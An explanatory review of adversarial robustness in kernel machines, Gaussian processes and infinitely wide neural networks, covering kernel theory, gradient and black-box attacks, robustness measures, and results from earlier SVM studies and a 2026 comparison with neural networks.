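# Adversarial vulnerability of kernel machines, Gaussian processes and infinitely wide neural networks

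## Kernel machines, Gaussian processes, wide networks and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. For instance, a neural network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. An attacker computes the change from the classifier rather than adding random noise. Researchers have studied the effect since about 2014, mostly in deep neural networks, and still disagree about its cause. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) lists several proposed causes, including the nearly linear behaviour of networks, the high dimension of their inputs, too little model capacity, and patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse.

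The last explanation concerns features, which in deep learning usually means the internal representation that a network learns during training. Several well-understood models don't learn such a representation. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples, using a similarity score that the user chose in advance. A Gaussian process predicts in much the same way and also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Neural networks become models of this kind when their layers are infinitely wide under a particular scaling. These models have explicit formulas for their predictions, so one can often calculate how they respond to an attack instead of only observing it.

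### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel is a function k(x, z) that takes two inputs and returns a number scoring their similarity. It must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real coefficients c₁, …, cₙ,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0.

Equivalently, the n × n matrix K of pairwise similarities (the kernel matrix, or Gram matrix) never has a negative eigenvalue. Writing r for the Euclidean distance between x and z, the common choices are:

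- Gaussian: k = exp(−r² / 2σ²)
- Laplacian: k = exp(−r / σ)
- Matérn with ν = 3/2: k = (1 + √3 r/σ) exp(−√3 r/σ)
- Matérn with ν = 5/2: k = (1 + √5 r/σ + 5r²/3σ²) exp(−√5 r/σ)
- polynomial: k = (x·z + c)ᵖ, with c ≥ 0 and p a positive whole number

The length scale σ is the distance over which similarity fades. The Matérn family has a smoothness parameter ν; the Laplacian kernel is its member at ν = 1/2, and the Gaussian is its limit as ν grows without bound. The Laplacian kernel has a kink where x equals z, while the Gaussian is infinitely differentiable. They also fade differently. At a distance of 2σ both equal 0.135, but at 5σ the Laplacian still gives 0.007 and the Gaussian only 0.000004. (Conventions vary. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, write the Gaussian kernel without the 2, so their bandwidth is √2 times the σ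 used here.)

Each kernel comes with exactly one space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. The simplest members are weighted sums of kernels centred on a few points, f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and the remaining members are limits of such sums. The inner product of k(·, x) and k(·, z) in this space is k(x, z) itself. Two useful facts follow. The value of f at any input is an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, which is the "reproducing" property in the name. And the squared size of f is

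‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

This RKHS norm is large for functions that change abruptly. Suppose f equals +1 at one point and −1 at another, under a Gaussian kernel of width σ. Its squared norm must be at least 2.3 if the points are 2σ apart, and at least 401 if they are 0.1σ apart. A function with a small norm therefore cannot change quickly between nearby inputs, which yields Lipschitz bounds for kernel classifiers.

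Training means choosing a function from this space that fits the labels y₁, …, yₙ without too large a norm:

minimise over f: Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + (λ/2) ‖f‖²

Here ℓ is a loss, the penalty for a poor fit at one training point, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the norm penalty. The space may have infinitely many dimensions, which makes the search look hopeless. The representer theorem reduces it to n numbers, because any solution has the form

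f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with one weight per training point. The argument is short. Split any candidate f into a part built from the kernels at the training points and a part orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the orthogonal part contributes nothing to f at the training points, so it cannot improve the fit, and it adds to the norm. The minimiser has to drop it. With several classes, each αᵢ becomes a vector with one entry per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

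The weights depend on the loss. When K is invertible and the loss is differentiable, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives αᵢ = −ℓ′(f(xᵢ))/λ, so the weight on a training point is the negative slope of the loss there, divided by the penalty λ. For labels of ±1, the weights are as follows.

Kernel ridge regression uses squared error, ½(y − f)², so αᵢ is the leftover error at point i divided by λ. This rearranges to the linear system (K + λI)α = y, which a computer can solve directly. As λ shrinks to zero, the function fits every training label exactly, including wrong ones.

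Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). Its slope is zero when y f(x) > 1, so training points in that range get weight zero and drop out of the prediction. The remaining points are the support vectors, and their weights are at most 1/λ in absolute value. Training finds the weights by solving a quadratic program.

Kernel logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). Its slope is never zero, so every training point has a nonzero weight αᵢ = yᵢ / [λ(1 + exp(yᵢ f(xᵢ)))]. Since f itself depends on the weights, there is no closed-form solution, and practitioners use gradient descent.

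### Gaussian processes and random features

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. A mean function (usually zero) and a covariance function specify it, and the covariance function is a kernel. To use it for prediction, one treats the unknown function as a draw from the process, assumes that each label equals the function value plus noise of variance τ², and conditions on the training data. Write k(x, X) for the row of similarities between x and the training inputs. The result at a new input x is again normal, with

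mean = k(x, X)(K + τ²I)⁻¹ y
variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x)

The posterior mean equals the kernel ridge regression prediction with λ = τ², so any perturbation that flips the sign of one also flips the sign of the other. Kanagawa and colleagues trace this equivalence to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. The Gaussian process also gives a variance, which depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels. With a single noiseless training point and a Gaussian kernel, the variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1σ and 0.98 at 2σ.

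A Gaussian process classifier passes the random function F through a squashing function s, such as s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and treats s(F(x)) as the probability of class +1, because class labels are not noisy real numbers. The distribution of F given the labels is then no longer normal, so practitioners approximate it by variational methods, by sampling, or by fitting a normal distribution at the peak of the exact one. The prediction averages s(F(x)) over the remaining uncertainty about F, so a large variance pulls the probability towards one half. Many researchers avoid this complication by treating the labels ±1 as regression targets, which lets them keep the exact formulas above.

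Kernel machines have a practical drawback, which is that prediction can require a comparison with every training point. With 60,000 images the kernel matrix holds 3.6 billion entries. Random features avoid it. Many kernels, the Gaussian and Laplacian among them, are averages over random directions w:

k(x, z) = E[ς(w·x) ς(w·z)],

where ς is a fixed nonlinearity (a cosine with a random phase, in these two cases). One draws m directions, stacks them as the rows of a matrix W, computes φ(x) = ς(Wx)/√m and trains only a linear layer on top, f(x) = θ·φ(x). As m grows, the inner product φ(x)·φ(z) approaches k(x, z). The model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays frozen at its random starting values. For the Gaussian kernel the directions come from a normal distribution; for the Laplacian they come from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, which now and then produces an enormous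 one.

### Networks of infinite width

Now let every layer of a network be random, and untrained. Each unit in a wide layer sums a great many random terms, so by the central limit theorem its value is close to normal, and in the limit of infinite width the network's output is a draw from a Gaussian process. Its covariance builds up layer by layer. For inputs with d coordinates, activation function φ and bias strength β,

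Σ₁(x, z) = x·z/d + β²
Σₗ₊₁(x, z) = E[φ(u)φ(v)] + β²,

where u and v are normal variables with the covariances that Σₗ assigns to x and z. Conditioning this process on training data amounts to exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that one can also reach it by gradient descent: freeze every layer except the last, train that one to convergence on squared error, and the predictions follow the same distribution.

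Training all the layers leads to a different kernel. Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w, and suppose the weights follow gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) on squared error at learning rate η. By the chain rule the output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, z) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(z).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Two inputs are similar under it when the same small change of weights moves both outputs. In an ordinary network Θ drifts as the weights change, and the equation has no simple solution. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that at infinite width Θ is not random even at the start, and that it stays constant throughout training. It has its own layer-by-layer formula,

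Θ₁ = Σ₁, Θₗ₊₁(x, z) = Θₗ(x, z) · E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] + Σₗ₊₁(x, z),

so it depends on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the initial weights, and on nothing in the data. The second term comes from training the last layer, the first from training those below it.

With Θ constant, the equation is linear and one can solve it exactly. Averaged over random initial weights, the prediction after training for time t is

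fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηΘt)) y,

where the unlabelled Θ is the n × n matrix on the training inputs. This is a kernel machine with weights α = Θ⁻¹(I − exp(−ηΘt))y. Training time plays the part of the ridge penalty. Along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue μ, gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−ημt) of the labels by time t, where ridge regression with kernel Θ would fit μ/(μ + λ). Both fit directions with large eigenvalues first, and as t grows to infinity the prediction becomes ridge regression with no penalty at all. The gaps between eigenvalues can be wide. On 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the error along the first direction shrinks about 42 times as fast as along the second. Tsilivis and Kempe later used the same directions to sort robust patterns from fragile ones.

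A single network's prediction also includes a random term left over from its initial output. Once training has converged, this term vanishes at the training points but not elsewhere. Lee and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution of predictions is still Gaussian but is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, so its variance can't be interpreted as Bayesian uncertainty, as a Gaussian process's variance can.

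Real networks have finite width, so how well the infinite-width limit describes them must be tested by experiment. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of depth four for 200 steps and found that the kernel grew visibly at width 500 but barely changed at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues found that real networks, including a wide residual network for images, closely matched their linear approximations at practical sizes, provided the learning rate stayed below a threshold.

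### Lazy training and feature learning

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach gave this behaviour its usual name, lazy training, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). Training is lazy when the weights move so little that the model stays close to its linear approximation around the starting point. Large width can cause this, but so can multiplying the output of almost any smooth model by a large factor c, provided the output is zero at the start. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by an amount of order 1/c. The loss falls a long way while the gradients, and with them the kernel, hardly change. When Chizat and colleagues pushed convolutional image networks into this regime, accuracy dropped to no better than that of some classical linear methods. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on hard tasks.

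The alternative to a fixed kernel is feature learning, in which the hidden representation, and so the effective kernel, changes to fit the data. Infinitely wide networks can also learn features. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied a broad family of rules for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with width. For every rule in the family under which training is stable and changes the network's output, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. They illustrated this with word embeddings, the vectors a network assigns to words. The embeddings of American cities and states separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit but stayed essentially as random as at initialisation in the kernel limit.

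*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes the choice between the two regimes as the choice of a single parameter, r. In a network of width n, training changes a hidden layer by an amount of size nʳ, and stable training allows r between 0 and 1/2. A hidden vector of n coordinates has size about √n, so r = 1/2 changes the representation by an amount comparable to its own size, while r = 0 leaves it almost unchanged. At finite width the behaviour varies smoothly between these extremes, so a real network is more or less lazy, and a comparison of "kernel" and "feature-learning" networks is usually a comparison of two values of r.

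A kernel machine can also learn features by changing its kernel. The recursive feature machine replaces k(x, z) with k(√M x, √M z), where the matrix M stretches some input directions and shrinks others. It starts from M = I, then alternates between fitting the weights α and setting M to the average outer product of the fitted function's input gradients. Directions along which the function varies strongly count for more in the next round. The method is a useful intermediate case because it starts as an ordinary kernel machine.

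### Budgets and attacks

A perturbation δ of an input x is adversarial when the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On a 28 × 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an l∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by up to about 3% of the pixel range, for an l2 length of up to 0.88. An l2 budget of 0.88 also lets the attacker change a single pixel from nearly black to nearly white.

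Attackers with full access to the model (white-box attackers) follow its gradient. Let L be the classifier's loss at the true label. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step,

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

which is the best possible move within an l∞ budget if the loss is linear in the input: every pixel shifts by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. Under an l2 budget the matching step is ε∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖. Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps and, after each one, moves the result back inside the budget and the valid pixel range. AutoPGD, now a standard tool, adjusts the step size as it goes.

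For a binary kernel machine these attacks are easy to write down, because the gradient is a weighted sum over training points. With a Gaussian kernel,

∇f(x) = −(1/σ²) Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ).

The attacker pushes the input towards nearby training examples of the other class and away from those of its own. Substituting the NTK and its weights gives the one-step attack on an infinitely wide network. Tsilivis and Kempe used this attack to compute perturbations without training any network.

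A black-box attacker can only query the model. One option is transfer: build adversarial examples against a substitute model and try them on the target, which works surprisingly often. Another is to estimate the gradient from queries. The SPSA method (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) draws a vector Δ of random +1s and −1s, queries the loss at x + aΔ and x − aΔ for a small a, and uses

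[L(x + aΔ) − L(x − aΔ)] / 2a · Δ

as a noisy gradient, averaged over many draws.

Black-box attacks can help detect gradient masking, where a model looks robust to white-box attacks only because its gradients vanish or are misleading. Gaussian kernels with short length scales are prone to this. At 15σ from the nearest training point, the kernel value is exp(−112.5), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so a gradient attack started there has no direction to follow even if the decision boundary is close. If a gradient-free attack breaks a model that withstood gradient-based attacks, the model had seemed robust only because those attacks were too weak.

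### Four measures of robustness

Robust accuracy at budget ε is measured as the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the measured value is an upper limit on the true one. For this reason, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, ran two white-box attacks on each model and reported the lower accuracy.

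An input's distance to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. Robust accuracy at a perturbation budget ε is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than ε from the boundary, so the distances of all test inputs determine the robust accuracy at every budget. Yadav and colleagues estimated these distances by bisection, raising and lowering the budget until they had bracketed the point at which an attack first succeeds. The estimates tend to be too large because an attack can miss a perturbation that would change the prediction.

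The Lipschitz constant Lip is the largest rate at which the score f can change per unit change of input, anywhere in the input space. If a binary classifier predicts the sign of f, an input x lies at least |f(x)|/Lip from the decision boundary, which makes the constant the natural tool for proving robustness. It must be computed for the attacker's norm. For l2 budgets it is the largest Euclidean length of the gradient, and for l∞ budgets it is the largest sum of the gradient's absolute entries.

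Dirichlet energy is the average of ‖∇f(x)‖² over the data distribution. Theorists like it because they can often calculate it exactly. Doubling the score f doubles its Lipschitz constant and quadruples its Dirichlet energy without moving the decision boundary, so comparing models by either measure requires a common scale.

An example shows how far these can come apart. Let inputs be uniform in a cube with sides of length 1, and let every one of them belong to class +1. The first classifier has the score x₁ + 0.5, a gentle slope along one axis. The other is what a kernel machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel can produce after fitting one mislabelled training point at the centre c of the cube:

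f(x) = 1 − 2 exp(−‖x − c‖² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.01.

Its score is almost exactly 1 everywhere except in a tiny pit around c, where it falls to −1.

| | Slope | Pit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unchanged inputs | 100% | above 99.999% |
| Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.05 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Smallest distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lipschitz constant (l2) | 1 | 121 |
| Dirichlet energy | 1 | 0.33 |

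The function with the pit is the smoother of the two by Dirichlet energy, but it is the only one an attacker can fool. An input 0.05 from the centre has a score of 0.99999 and a gradient of length 0.004, so nothing close to it looks dangerous. A change of length 0.038 still flips the prediction. The gradient points directly away from the centre, so a single l2 gradient step of 0.05 against it lands at the bottom of the pit.

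Making the pit narrower widens the disagreement. At σ = 0.001 the energy falls tenfold, to 0.033, and the Lipschitz constant rises tenfold, but the share of inputs within reach of a 0.05 attack falls only from 0.10% to 0.06%, because it depends mainly on the attacker's budget and much less on the pit's size. Thirty such pits, if well separated, together have the same energy as the gentle slope and expose about 1.7% of inputs. In d dimensions the energy of one pit is proportional to σᵈ⁻², so above two dimensions narrow pits add almost nothing to the average. The Lipschitz constant, by contrast, overstates the vulnerability. For the input 0.05 from the centre it guarantees safety only up to 0.008, under a quarter of the true distance, and it applies the steepness of one spot to the whole cube.

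### The question

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. Learning features means changing the internal representation to suit the data, which ordinary kernel machines, Gaussian processes and lazily trained networks do not do. Tsilivis and Kempe also use "feature" for any function of the input that helps predict the label, whether robust or fragile, and a fixed kernel can rely on fragile features in this sense. Adversarial examples in a kernel machine would therefore count against the claim that they require a learned representation, but not against the claim that the data contain fragile patterns.

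It is also unsettled how vulnerable these models are. Earlier attacks and several proofs had suggested that kernel models are fragile. Yadav and colleagues found that tuned kernel machines were harder to fool than standardly trained networks on simple image datasets, though the kernel machines' accuracy also fell as the perturbation budget grew. If models that learn no features are vulnerable, does feature learning explain why adversarial examples exist at all, or only how large a perturbation they need and what form it takes?

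## Attacks on support vector machines, 2013 to 2021

The first gradient attacks on kernel machines came from computer security, where spammers and malware authors have a practical reason to fool classifiers. Earlier methods could evade only linear classifiers and a few others with simple decision boundaries. Biggio, Corona and colleagues ran gradient descent on the classifier's score in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, online 2017). This method works for any differentiable classifier, including a support vector machine with a Gaussian or polynomial kernel.

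### Handwritten digits and malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on a linear support vector machine trained on 100 MNIST images of 3s and 7s. They altered a 3 while limiting the l1 norm of the change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, to 5,000 grey levels. This allows an average change of about 6 grey levels per pixel, out of a range of 255. The attack reliably changed the prediction to 7, although the altered digit looked very little like a 7.

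Their main experiment attacked detectors of PDF malware that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Deleting a keyword tends to corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50. The corpus held 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and the experimenters set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones. With five to ten added keywords, almost every malicious file evaded the linear machine. The Gaussian machine took more additions to evade, but its miss rate also rose with the number of additions. An attacker without access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a substitute on only 100 files labeled by the detector.

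A successful attack proves that adversarial examples exist, however crude the method. The kernels in these experiments were fixed in advance, so adversarial examples do not require a learned representation. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that they do not exist. In the same experiments, small neural networks looked much more robust than either support vector machine under plain gradient descent. Biggio and colleagues traced this to the networks' output, which was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the descent could not start for many files. They then added a "mimicry" term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless files. This helped the attacker greatly against the networks and also against a Gaussian machine with a narrow kernel. It made the attack on the linear machine less effective, because the plain gradient already gave the most direct route.

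### Linearity and flexibility

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that models are vulnerable because they are too linear. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes a linear score w·x by w·η. With an l∞ budget of ε, the fast gradient sign method, which they introduced in the same paper, changes the score by

ε Σⱼ |wⱼ| = ε m n,

where n is the number of pixels and m the average absolute weight. The allowance per pixel stays fixed as n grows, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. At ε = 0.25, their attack raised the error of a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, since designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier.

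If this is right, strongly nonlinear models should do better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose score for a class is a bell-shaped function around a centre. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it misclassified 55.4% of the attacked images, compared with 89.4% for a deep network with piecewise linear "maxout" units and 99.9% for a linear classifier. Its average confidence was 1.2% on those mistakes and 60.6% on unchanged images. They called RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence when they misclassify an image.

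A model that misclassifies more than half of the attacked images has adversarial examples by the usual definition, even if its confidence on them is low. Low confidence helps only if the system is allowed to decline to answer. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) used this approach. It put RBF units on top of a deep feature extractor, rejected inputs below a confidence threshold, and reported resistance to several attacks with slightly worse classification.

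The comparison also favoured the RBF network, because the fast gradient sign method is only approximate for a bell-shaped score, and a better attack could have pushed the error above 55.4%. An RBF network with one centre per class is much simpler than a Gaussian support vector machine, which may keep thousands of training points as centres.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, put the blame on low flexibility relative to the difficulty of the task, and proved a version of the claim. Let ρ be the average l2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, with means m₁ and m₂, that no input is longer than M, and that a linear classifier w·x has error rate R. Then

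ρ ≤ ½ ‖m₁ − m₂‖ + 2MR.

If the class means are close together, every accurate linear classifier has a boundary close to the data, whatever the training method. Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar bound for quadratic classifiers xᵀAx, which are exactly the functions that a kernel machine with k(x, z) = (x·z)² can represent. There the matrices of second moments, E[xxᵀ], take the place of the means. Two classes can have nearly equal means and very different second moments, so the quadratic bound often leaves room for a robust classifier where the linear one doesn't. (It is an upper limit, and does not guarantee that training finds such a classifier.)

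They illustrated this with images that contain one bright line, either vertical or horizontal. They also added a small amount a to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtracted a from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by total brightness. On a 2 × 2 image with a = 0.05, a change of length 0.1 is enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction by multiplying pairs of pixels. It is equally accurate, but fooling it on the same image takes a change of length 0.71.

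To see whether the pattern held for real data, Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, using 2,000 training images, each scaled to length 1. They then searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that changed each prediction.

| Kernel | Test error | Average smallest perturbation found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 |
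| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 |

The more flexible kernels were both more accurate and harder to fool, the opposite of what one would expect if overfitting caused adversarial examples. Even for the best of them, the average distance to an adversarial example was well below 0.72, the average distance to the nearest image of the other digit. The measured adversarial distances are also only upper limits on the true ones. Fawzi and colleagues noted that Gaussian-kernel machines often give one class only "small pockets" of the input space and the other class everything else. Inputs of the second class may then lie far from any boundary, so an average over both classes can hide how vulnerable the first class is.

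### Why gradient attacks stall on a narrow Gaussian kernel

Narrowing a Gaussian kernel makes a classifier more flexible, but it also makes gradient masking more likely. A training point with weight α at distance r from the input contributes to the gradient a vector of length

|α| · (r/σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²).

Differentiating with respect to the distance r gives a factor of 1 − r²/σ², so a support vector's contribution to the gradient is largest at r = σ, where it equals about 0.61/σ per unit of weight. It then falls rapidly. With σ = 1 and r = 10, it is 10e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹. If a machine has 10,000 support vectors, all at least that far away and with weights no larger than 10 in magnitude, the whole gradient has a length of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. An attack that takes steps in proportion to the gradient then barely changes the input.

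Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length solves that problem but leaves a second one, which is the direction. Take an input x that is 6 away from a support vector p of its own class and 8 away from a support vector q of the other class, with equal weights. The ratio of q's contribution to p's is

(8/6) · exp(−(8² − 6²)/2σ²).

At σ = 5 this is 0.76, so the gradient reflects both points. At σ = 1 it is about one in a million, so the attacker learns only how to move away from p, not where the other class lies.

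Narrowing the kernel does not necessarily move the boundary. If p and q were the only support vectors, the prediction would depend only on which of them is nearer, so the boundary would be the plane halfway between them for every σ. If the lines from x to p and from x to q meet at a right angle, that plane is 1.4 away from x, and an attacker who moves straight away from p crosses it after about 2.3. If p and q are less than 5.3 apart, an attacker moving in that direction never crosses it.

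In practice, support vector machines usually add a constant b to the score, which makes the attacker's task harder. Far from all training points, the kernel terms vanish and the score is close to b, so the prediction is the same everywhere in that region. An attack can therefore move an input of the class that b favours into this region without changing its label, even if a short step in another direction would have changed it.

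An attack may have a low success rate against a narrow kernel because the boundary is far away or because the gradient does not point towards it. The second explanation is probably minor for the table above. At σ² = 0.1, a training image 0.72 away still has a kernel value of about 0.07, which leaves a usable gradient.

### Varying the length scale

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, tested how much the length scale matters. They trained Gaussian support vector machines on pairs of MNIST digits and counted an attack as successful if gradient descent changed the prediction within 30 steps. For 3s and 4s, with their kernel parameter γ converted to σ = 1/√(2γ), they found:

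| σ | Accuracy on unchanged images | Attacks that turned a 3 into a 4 | Attacks that turned a 4 into a 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 3.8 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

Accuracy barely changed, while the attack's success rate fell from 100% to almost zero. Every attack succeeded against linear machines trained on the same digits. Han and Rubinstein found a similar drop in success rate on USPS, a dataset of digits from postal envelopes, and a more gradual one on a spam filter. They could also predict the drop without running an attack, by computing the share of support vectors that had a support vector of the opposite class within about 2.8σ. When that share was low, gradient descent usually failed.

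Some of the successes in the table required large changes. When Han and Rubinstein limited the change to 0.3 per pixel and 39.2 in total (pixels ranged from 0 to 1), the success rates at σ = 7.1 fell from 100% to 34.5% and 44.4%.

They concluded that a carefully chosen narrow kernel protects against gradient descent at no cost in accuracy. Their own second attack shows how little that protection is worth when the attacker changes method. In a problem with all ten digits, instead of lowering the top class score f₁, or the difference f₁ − f₂ between the top two, the new attack lowers the ratio f₁/f₂. The benefit is easiest to see if each score consists of a single kernel term, centred on p for the true class and on q for the runner-up. Then

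f₁/f₂ ∝ exp((‖x − q‖² − ‖x − p‖²) / 2σ²).

The terms in ‖x‖² cancel, leaving an exponent that is linear in x with gradient (p − q)/σ². Descending the ratio therefore moves the input in the direction from p to q for any length scale. The difference f₁ − f₂ lacks this property because the larger exponential dominates the other.

At σ = 1, gradient descent had fooled two such machines on about 24% of test images. The ratio attack fooled these two and three others on 100%, with an average total change of about 18, or 0.02 per pixel. The machines had looked robust because of gradient masking. The ratio attack also succeeded every time at the other length scales Han and Rubinstein tried, from about 0.2 to 7. Adversarial examples they built against one machine fooled another, trained on different images, 65% to 72% of the time.

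On USPS digits, the ratio attack succeeded only 71.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for gradient descent. The runner-up's score was always negative on that dataset, and lowering a ratio with a negative denominator can raise the correct class's score. The attack is also useless with only two classes, because one score is the negative of the other and the ratio is always −1. Han and Rubinstein therefore had no stronger attack to run on the two-digit machines in the table, and the success rates of 1.6% and 5.3% on those machines may reflect either real distance from the boundary or an uninformative gradient.

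### Comparisons with neural networks

Wang's MIT master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (2021), compared kernel classifiers with neural networks and found them "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own. They report that it found support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels not robust, whereas they found properly tuned kernels robust. Wang also gave theoretical evidence that accuracy on unchanged inputs and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned. On this view, training for ordinary accuracy will not produce a robust classifier by luck, so one has to choose a suitable family of models or optimise for robustness directly.

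The early experiments don't establish which kind of model is more robust. In the PDF experiments, the networks' advantage depended on an attack that stalled on flat regions, and Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack that suits nearly linear networks better than RBF networks. The results also depend on tuning. In Han and Rubinstein's ten-digit problem, the Gaussian machines with σ = 3.2 reached only 87% accuracy, below both the linear machines' 89% to 92% and the 95% reached by Gaussian machines with σ = 1. Gradient descent attacks succeeded on about 92% of images at σ = 3.2 and 24% at σ = 1, so a network with an attack success rate between those figures would have looked more or less robust than kernel machines depending on the σ chosen.

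## Kernel machines and neural networks under the same attacks: the 2026 comparison

Five years after Wang's thesis, Yadav and colleagues tuned kernel machines and neural networks for accuracy and ran the same attacks on both. They concluded that kernel machines are "natively more robust", meaning without any training against attacks. Their results support this for small greyscale images under fairly large perturbations. The evidence from other data is weaker, and their most striking result may be partly due to the attacks they chose.

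### Models, tuning and attacks

Of the five image datasets, FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST's handwritten digits) contain 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images. SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) contain colour photographs. Three more datasets are tables of records about people, bank customers and websites.

The kernel machines were ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression, each with a Laplacian or a Gaussian kernel. The neural networks were fully connected with two to five layers, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger one). Yadav and colleagues also adversarially trained fully connected networks, LeNets and one type of kernel machine, and tested random features and recursive feature machines.

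For each type of model, they kept the settings with the highest accuracy on unchanged validation images. An exception was the adversarially trained kernel machine for ten-class problems, whose length scale they chose partly for robustness. The selection did not favour robust settings for the kernel machines without adversarial training.

The two white-box attacks were AutoPGD and projected gradient descent (PGD) with 100 steps, each a tenth of the budget. Both search for perturbations that raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the true class. The l∞ budgets went up to 55/255, or about 22% of the pixel range. Yadav and colleagues attacked classifiers for the full ten-class problems and, on a greyscale dataset, for each of the 45 pairs of classes.

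### Results on greyscale images

The table shows robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent, for models without adversarial training. A budget of 0 means unchanged images.

| Model | FashionMNIST, 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, 0 | 8/255 | 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
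| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |

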